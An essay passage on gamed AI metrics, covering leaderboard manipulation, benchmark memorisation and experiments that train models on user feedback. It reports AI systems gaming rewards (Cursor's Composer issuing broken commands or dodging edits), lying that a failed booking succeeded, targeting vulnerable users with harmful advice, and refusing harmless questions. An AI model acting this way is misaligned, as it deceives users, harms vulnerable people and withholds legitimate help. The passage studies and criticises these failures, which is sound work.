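The researchers concluded that Arena data improves a model's performance on the Arena without making it better in general. The first claim is well supported, since the win rate more than doubled with very little tuning. The evidence for the second is weaker because it comes from MMLU, which asks academic questions that chat transcripts would hardly help a model answer. Conversations from another chatbot's users would be a better check. If the model had also improved on those, the Arena data would have taught it to answer people's questions better, which is what most developers want.

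### The organisers' reply

The Arena's organisers promised some changes but disputed most of the criticism. They wrote that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for, and that they had published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024. They also said they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues had counted four for Cohere, all entered for their experiment, but their count left out the image leaderboard.

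Part of the disagreement was about definitions. The organisers objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put the share at 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the audit's own estimate to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree about the data.

They disagreed more seriously about how much a company gains from private testing. Singh and colleagues simulated this, and their paper gives two different results, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note linked to the organisers' reply, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve and that the result depended entirely on how wide the researchers made the curve. The organisers ran their own simulation with identical models and real Arena data. After 50 versions and 3,000 votes, the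 best score was only about 11 points too high.

Luck alone could plausibly produce that figure. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about six points, and the highest-rated of 50 identical models would appear about 14 points better than it is. An 11-point lead amounts to fewer than two extra votes in every 100, and it shrinks as new votes come in.

But the versions a company tests usually differ. If visitors really prefer some of them, choosing the best of 27 raises the score by more than luck alone would, and the advantage remains after release. The organisers see this as the purpose of a benchmark, and The Decoder quotes their view that helping models optimise for millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". Whether they are right depends on what visitors reward. OpenAI's test users preferred HH, the sycophantic update that the company withdrew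 within days.

The organisers also rejected the training experiment, because ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the Arena's. That correlation is a good reason to trust it for ordinary models, but the correlation might be weaker for a model trained on Arena data, as Goodhart's law would predict. If human visitors had voted as GPT-4o did, the rise in the win rate would equal about 200 points. The true effect could be much smaller and still exceed the benefit of luck in private testing.

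In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed by an early reply from the organisers, who stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. He thought this missed the point, since the company can see the scores before choosing which model to release. He wanted a footnote on each top model giving the number of versions its developer had tried and their scores.

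### What the Arena changed

The organisers have since fixed several of the problems. In July 2025 they began giving less weight to the most common kinds of battle, so that a model's rating depends less on how often visitors see it. In September they started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. They now label scores from anonymous pre-release testing "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, and they keep a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had practically stopped appearing, although the official list had only 47.

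Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants a score published before a model's full release must also confirm in writing that the model tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, the organisers remove the model until they can test it again.

The leaderboard's operators did not adopt the audit's main recommendations, which were to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. A later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Readers therefore still can't tell whether the top model was a company's only entry or the best of 30 versions.

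Since July 2026, Arena has ranked some models with reward models trained on millions of visitors' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. This is faster than waiting for votes, but a developer with enough Arena data could build a similar reward model and train a model to score well on it. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, that kind of training eventually made answers worse. Another new Arena leaderboard counts factual accuracy as well as preference, which should make it harder for a model to gain points by telling people what they want to hear.

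Its ranking of AI agents had a subtler fault. One of the scores, "steerability", measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit, while one that made many had many chances to earn it. In September 2026 the organisers changed the definition to count every turn they could judge, including those the model got right the first time.

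### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison quoted, said that the Maverick model offered excellent performance for its cost, with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". People soon noticed that the model on the leaderboard was not the one they could download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had optimised the ranked version for conversation. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes one provider, evidently Meta, that tested 27 private versions and then took second place.

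Meta had called that version experimental, so it had partly disclosed the difference, but many readers would still have assumed that the score belonged to the model Meta was releasing. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the organisers wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the customised model's battles and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

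The drop from second to 32nd is the clearest public sign of how much tuning a model for voters can improve its ranking. The ranked version wasn't necessarily a worse product, since visitors preferred its answers and some customers might have too. But a developer who chose Llama 4 because of the ranking received a different version from the one that placed second.

Rumours also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president for generative AI, called this "simply not true", as ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

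Both men could be right, because a company can mislead people by combining the best scores from different versions of a model, without training on test questions. Suppose one version scores 80 for conversation and 60 for maths, while another scores 65 and 75. If the company reports 80 and 75, it is reporting results that no single version achieved. LeCun had fallen out with Meta's new AI leadership and had reason to be harsh, but his account fits what outsiders had already found on the Arena. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, as VnExpress' *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* reports.

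A few weeks after the release, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Patel asked Zuckerberg about Maverick's position on the Arena, which was 35th by then. Zuckerberg answered that optimising too much for such benchmarks "has led us astray", because it had not produced the best product, the most usage or the best feedback in Meta AI, the company's assistant. He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version had no such tuning.

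Zuckerberg described Meta's real benchmark as "basically user value in Meta AI". The company judged this by the value people reported, what they said they wanted, and their "revealed preferences", meaning what their behaviour suggests they want. Patel objected that other companies' models couldn't be compared on this measure. Zuckerberg thought Meta might be able to test some of them in its own product.

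Chief executives rarely say this much about internal metrics. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to play down a leaderboard where his model had just done badly, but his description is plausible, since Meta makes money from products rather than rankings. The alternative also has problems. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric also drew on both surveys and behaviour, and staff soon worried that it rewarded misinformation and anger. Outsiders noticed the switch on the Arena, but they can't check what Meta measures inside its own product.

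### xAI's coding contractors

Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had used contractors to raise its model Grok's rank on WebDev Arena. On this leaderboard, visitors ask two models to build a web page and vote for the better result. The contractors worked through Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. Internal documents named Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model to beat. The Arena's chief executive said that collecting data to improve a model was a standard part of training.

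The documents show that xAI explicitly targeted a leaderboard position, but they don't show how much of the contractors' work went into the released model. The report also contains no sign that xAI had one version ranked and released another, as Meta had. xAI's contractors were apparently making Grok better at the kind of task on which the leaderboard's visitors would judge it.

Some of this practice would probably help real customers, since a model that has studied many good web pages should build better ones. But visitors mostly see the finished page, so they are unlikely to notice a security hole or code too tangled for the next programmer to change. A higher rank would therefore be decent evidence that Grok's pages looked and worked better during a few minutes of use, but much weaker evidence that Grok had become a better programmer.

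### New questions for old benchmarks

Researchers have long written new test questions to check whether high scores reflect real ability. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The researchers thought the new images were probably slightly harder. The models nevertheless stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old tests corresponded to even larger improvements on the new ones. Years of competition had therefore produced real progress, although the old scores overstated how accurate the models would be on new images.

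Language models are more likely to have been trained on the test questions, because their training data includes large parts of the internet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), most of them at Scale AI, wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a set of school word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports that some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models' scores fell very little. Scores tended to fall more for models that could reproduce GSM8K's text more easily, which suggests that these models had partly memorised it.

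New questions can't detect every advantage. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar exercises without using the test itself, and the model will then do well on both old and new questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same practice before the test. Newer models had appeared much better than older ones trained with similar computing power, but after equal practice the difference largely disappeared.

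Suppose Grok and a rival both build web pages for a new group of visitors, and Grok wins 60% of the votes. Memorised pages can't explain the lead, but extra training on web pages could. If both models are then trained on the same 10,000 pages and Grok's share falls to 50%, the extra training explains the whole lead. A customer who wants a web page today should still choose Grok, but a company choosing a model to train further for its own purposes has no reason to prefer it.

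In 2025 researchers began testing models on competition problems soon after the organisers published them, before developers could have trained on them. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found strong signs that models had been trained on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. However, the best models also did well on new problems from some harder competitions. OpenAI inspected SWE-bench Verified in 2026 and found that all three leading models it tested had memorised details of some tasks. Memorisation is clearly common, but it usually seems to explain some but not most of a leading model's score.

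### Right once or right every time

Even on completely new questions, a model can score well and still be unreliable. Benchmarks usually report how often a model answers correctly on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often 18 models got simple questions right every time. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in each family test the same skill but differ in details such as names, colours or clause order.

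Each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times, the chance that four of those answers, drawn at random, are all correct is

c(c − 1)(c − 2)(c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3).

A question scores 1 if all six answers are correct, but only 1/3 if five are. Multiplying the scores for the four questions gives the chance that all 16 answers in the family, four per question, are correct. So a model that gets only one of the 24 tries wrong has answered 96% of them correctly, but scores 33% for the family.

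The table shows some of the results at each model's highest tested reasoning effort.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on four tries at the same question | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

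Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but more than 29 points behind on whole families. Part of the larger gap arises because Claude Opus 5.5 was cautious and refused to answer some of these harmless questions. Without the refusals, it would have scored 67.4% on whole families.

GPT-6.2 Astra mostly fails the same few questions every time, so it gets all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If its mistakes were spread at random, it would do so in only about 70%. Because these failures repeat, asking again seldom helps, but its developer can find them with ordinary testing. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

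How much consistency matters depends on the job. A person who asks for a recipe can ask again if the answer is silly. But if an automated process has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, the process succeeds only about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time. A leaderboard that scores single tries would show this improvement as less than one percentage point.

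The results are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Four people also answered the first question of each family, and only 90.8% of their answers were right, even after the researchers dropped any question that more than one of the four got wrong. The researchers didn't ask them to answer 16 times, but if their mistakes were random, an average person would get all 16 answers in a family right only about a fifth of the time.

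Models and people fail at different things. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. In another 8%, a model either gave the standard answer to a famous riddle that the researchers had changed or accepted a false premise in the question. The riddle errors look like a small-scale version of the memorisation that Zhang and colleagues found.

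The scores also depend on how long a model may reason before it answers. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for whole families fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. A company can therefore report the score from its most expensive setting while most of its customers use a cheaper, much less reliable one.

### Scores that are hard to fake

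Machine-checked proofs leave little room for these distortions, because a program such as Lean verifies that every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Making a proof longer, more confident or more flattering does not help it pass. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and a reported Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Models could not have memorised solutions to these problems, because nobody had solved them.

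Choosing the best of many attempts is also harmless when a proof checker can verify them. If an AI system fails 9,999 times and then produces a proof that Lean accepts, the theorem is proved, and nobody needs to discount the result for luck. Whether a model succeeds at least once is therefore a sensible measure for a mathematician with a proof checker. It is a poor measure for somebody who wants to know how many mugs are in a picture and can't check the answer, because a model that succeeds once in many attempts can still be wrong most of the time.

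Programming contests come close to this standard. In the ICPC, a university competition, teams write programs to solve new problems, and the judges run each program on hidden tests. Google DeepMind's system performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 world finals. Everyday software is harder to score this way, as OpenAI found when the tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions.

Even with a proof checker like Lean, someone who understands the subject has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. A small change, such as an extra assumption, can turn a famous open problem into an easy exercise, and Lean will accept a proof of either. Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a long proof.

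The number of proofs would also be a poor target for a company. It wouldn't show how many problems the company had tried and failed to solve, or how much each success had cost. And a research team could raise the number by proving thousands of theorems that no mathematician needs.

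## Experiments that train models on a chosen metric

Experimenters can choose a metric, train or select a model with it, and compare the result with a model made without it. Auditors start from a finished model, so they can rarely tell which metric made it behave as it does. Three companies have published such experiments on products in daily use. Academic researchers have used simulated users to try rewards that would be unethical to test on people.

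### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make the conversations more engaging. The company trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. It did not change the model's parameters after that. GPT-J wrote four versions of each reply, and a small reward model picked the one to send.

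The team trained the reward model on records of user behavior and compared three definitions of a good reply: the user kept talking, the user didn't press the button to request a different reply, or both. They tested each version, along with GPT-J without a reward model, on a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to plain GPT-J.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users retained at day 30 |
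|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Rewarding long conversations produced the longest ones, but it raised retention only half as much as rewarding replies that users accepted. The gap is about twice its margin of error, so the order is probably right. A team that chose among the three versions by conversation length would have picked the worst one for retention. Irvine and colleagues call retention the overall metric that companies often aim for. The result fits Bing's experience that more activity in one session can be a bad sign.

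Picking the best of four replies is mild selection (d² is about 0.6 in the best-of-n formula), yet it raised retention by up to 30%. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training records added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Irvine and colleagues don't report whether users became happier, lonelier or more dependent, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra visits were good for them.

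### "Love" reactions at Meta

Meta went further and trained the model itself on users' reactions. People who use its assistant, Meta AI, can react to a reply with a heart, called a "love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) favored hearts because they were easy to interpret and correlated with retention. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Thumbs-up clicks were more weakly correlated with retention.

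The team used three reward models to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. One scored helpfulness, one scored safety, and one predicted whether a reply would get a heart. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for the heart prediction was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each of the three trained models then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on love | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
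|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The paper's headline figure is a 28% increase in love reactions, or 280 more per million replies. The helpfulness score fell by 16%, and the safety score also fell for both models trained on love reactions. The introduction nevertheless describes the increase as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Both scores come from reward models rather than people, so users may have noticed a smaller or larger decline.

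The goodbyes arose because users often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the highest weight on love sometimes said goodbye in every turn, and the two love-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. But if "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart after training, the extra goodbyes explain only about two of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone. Han and colleagues found the change in tone by reading replies and running a sentiment classifier. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

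Chai's reward made conversations longer and Meta's made them shorter, although both companies had chosen signals they expected to correlate with retention. Han and colleagues don't report retention for the three models, so we can't tell whether the link between hearts and retention still held after training on hearts.

They also recommend the love model as an offline evaluation. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests, and they suggest that Meta could block any release that scored worse. They add that it should be used only alongside other checks, which seems essential because the love model tended to give low scores to justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal may have had similar weaknesses, but OpenAI has not published a comparison like Meta's.

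### Accepted code at Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. In 2025 the company began training Tab's model on whether people accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. Suppose Tab should make a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

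0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero only when p is above 25%.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If programmers had accepted 30 suggestions out of 100 before, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. They apparently got as much use from Tab with fewer interruptions.

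GitHub once used a separate program to filter suggestions from Copilot, a rival product. The program estimated how promising each suggestion was and hid those that scored below 15%, without changing the underlying model. GitHub's more recent *The road to better completions* describes also using reinforcement learning to teach a model what makes a suggestion useful.

Acceptance is an incomplete measure, because a programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. Cursor also tracks whether edits made by Composer, its coding agent, stay in the project. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. In an A/B test, 2.28% more edits persisted and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are far smaller than Meta's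 28%, but the metrics are closer to what a programmer wants.

Training also exposed two faults in the reward. Composer works by issuing commands, for example to read a file. At first Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid command, so Composer could avoid a bad score on a task it would probably fail by issuing a broken one. It began to do so, and engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Second, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad edits by asking a clarifying question instead. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until staff noticed and changed the reward.

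The engineers argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because people trying to finish their work will complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model". That is true, but most of the difficulty is in designing such a reward. Programmers soon notice when an agent stops editing, but they are less likely to notice a security hole.

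### Singling out vulnerable users

A company's average results can also hide what a model does to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters that had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

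In one setting, the model had to book something, such as a flight, with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. After training, the model often told users the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree with even their most extreme views.

The most important experiment used conversations like those with a therapist. Some users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. At first those descriptions implied that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made these users easier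 to recognise. But the result held when the researchers removed that hint and left other differences between the groups.

The model could earn the most reward only by treating the two groups differently, so it could learn targeting without any intention to harm anyone. Targeting is also hard to detect. If 2% of users were vulnerable and the model harmed all of them and nobody else, a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harm. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users also scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the bad advice.

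### Competing for sales, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a market in which models compete for an audience. They trained two models with about eight billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between two messages. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning message, and a second also taught them to predict the audience's comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories for harmful content.

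The table gives results for the second method. The last two columns show the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product, and the share of other messages that contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
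| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The study's best-known figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation. It comes from Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or from about 17 posts to 49. That increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on sales is much weaker. Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The paper's summary pairs this 14% rise in misleading pitches with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods.

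El and Zou conclude that making models more competitive made them less honest. The results only partly support this, because Llama's posts became more accurate as they won more attention. With the simpler method, Qwen's misleading pitches rose by more than half, although it won no more sales than before. Perhaps some of the increase came from training a model on its own writing, regardless of what the audience liked. A third group of models, trained on messages chosen at random, would help separate these causes.

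When the researchers described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography, populist messages and misleading pitches still increased. Election disinformation did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The models' persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but that test didn't measure whether people preferred misleading descriptions.

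### Why tests reward guessing

A metric can encourage false statements even when no audience enjoys them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of the problem to how benchmarks award points. Most give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

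p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Saying "I don't know" scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right scores p on average, so answering is never worse and is better whenever there is any chance of being right. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday at random will be wrong 364 times out of 365, but will still score more on average than someone who admits not knowing.

To change this, a test can subtract c points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes p − c(1 − p), which is above zero only if

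p > c/(1 + c).

If the test's designers want a model to stay silent below a confidence of t, they set c/(1 + c) = t, so the penalty c is t/(1 − t). That is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Cursor's reward for Tab follows the same rule. It gives 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion and takes away 0.25 for a rejected one. The penalty is a third of the reward, so the threshold is 25%.

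In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models can both answer 60 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, one guesses and is right a quarter of the time, while the other responds "I don't know."

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty of 1 | Score with penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing model | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
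| Candid model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A company that picks its model by the usual score will release the model that makes 30 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, IFEval and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that one more test for false answers would help much while most other benchmarks reward guessing. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the existing benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in each question, so that a model can adjust to it.

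The algebra shows which answers earn more points, but not how many of a chatbot's false statements come from training it to earn those points. To measure that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues show that a model can be expected to make errors after its first training, before it is trained to earn points, even if every text it learned from was true. This is especially so for facts that appear only once. The penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. A reward can also cause the opposite problem by making it too safe to do nothing, as with Composer's clarifying questions.

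### Over-optimizing a reward model

In the studies so far, the researchers tried only a few strengths of optimization. Gao and colleagues traced the whole curve in 2022, and much later work builds on theirs. The large reward model that stood in for human judges had six billion parameters, and the smaller ones that imitated it had between three million and three billion. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed a different curve from the one for best-of-n:

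R = d(α − β ln d).

As before, d is the distance from the original model. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gain peaks at 3.1 at a distance of about 10, then falls to 2.0 at a distance of 20 and to zero at 28. The small reward model's score generally keeps rising throughout.

The researchers fitted the best-of-n curve to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both reduced the damage, but a reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't improve the true score at a given distance from the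 original model.

Fresh feedback looks more promising. If a team covers the same distance in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the formula predicts an additional gain of βd ln k. In the example, two stages would raise the gain at a distance of 20 from 2.0 to 6.2. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. The prediction might support Cursor's five-hour cycle, although fresh feedback doesn't help if users keep rewarding the wrong thing.

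*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. The same formula fits well when GPT-4's preferences serve as the true measure. The paper also tested correcting for long answers, but this didn't fix over-optimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 to find out how much optimization a given amount of feedback can support, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The ceiling on the gain rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the ceiling by about 41%.

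All these curves treat a judge model's scores as the true measure of quality. They show the gap between the reward model's scores and the judge's, but not the gap between the judge's scores and what is good for people. If the judge gives flattering answers higher scores, the "true" score can rise as answers become more flattering.

### Larger models, mixed rewards and attempted remedies

The simulated users are the weakest part of the evidence on manipulation, since the researchers decided what those users would reward. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would have to behave that way. This seems plausible, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o gives it some support. But the experiments don't show how often a commercial chatbot would find such users, or how strongly it would respond to them.

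Most of the models were also small by the standards of commercial chatbots. But harmful behaviour also increased in a 27-billion-parameter model, and Meta's model had 70 billion parameters, so the effects don't seem to disappear with size. A larger model might follow a company's rules more reliably, but it might also be better at recognising who is easy to please. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the reward model, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

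Most of these experiments reward one signal, while commercial developers combine many. Meta's study is the closest to company practice, and it suggests that combining signals gives only partial protection. Love made up 9% of the total weight at the lower setting, where the helpfulness score still fell by 4%, and 23% at the higher setting. A company with dozens of signals might give each less weight than love had in Meta's study, but several could push in the same direction, as OpenAI believes happened in April 2025.

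The remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to the training, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy conversations. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, which would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and started trying to talk users out of travelling. Reading the model's reasoning would have been a poor safeguard, because the model nearly always justified the harmful advice there as good for the user.

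Cursor's repairs seem to have worked better than Meta's. Cursor's engineers tracked how often Composer edited code as well as its reward, which helped them see what had gone wrong and correct the rule that had caused it. Problems with tone are much harder to diagnose and fix this way. Meta's team mainly lowered the weight on love reactions until the repeated goodbyes disappeared. For future work, they suggest optimizing for love reactions only among replies that already score high on helpfulness, which would make helpfulness a guardrail metric instead of one part of a sum.

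## Safety measurements and the decision to release

A company can also use a guardrail at the end of development, but few safety tests can block a launch. Most of the ones that can measure whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by designing a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer networks or speeding up AI research faster than people can supervise it. The company describes a dangerous level of ability in advance, and a model that reaches it needs stronger protections before release. System cards often include scores for flattery, false statements and many other faults, but no threshold that would have blocked the launch.

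### Who sets the thresholds

The table compares the frameworks that three companies had in 2025.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone he appoints, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | A corporate governance body | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" |
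| What a model needs once it reaches a threshold | Safeguards that meet OpenAI's standard for that level | A safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Protections from the next of Anthropic's safety levels |

Each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges whether the protections are good enough. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

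AI companies can also change their own thresholds, which English hospital managers could not do with their waiting-time limits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects to a larger change. He says the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since a threshold written two years ago can fit today's models badly.

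A poor result on a safety test doesn't have to delay a release if the test has no threshold. In April 2025 Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, although its automated safety scores were 4.1% worse than its predecessor's for text and 9.6% worse for questions about images. Google attributed part of the decline to false alarms by the scoring program. That may be right, but it means staff decided how seriously to take the score after seeing it.

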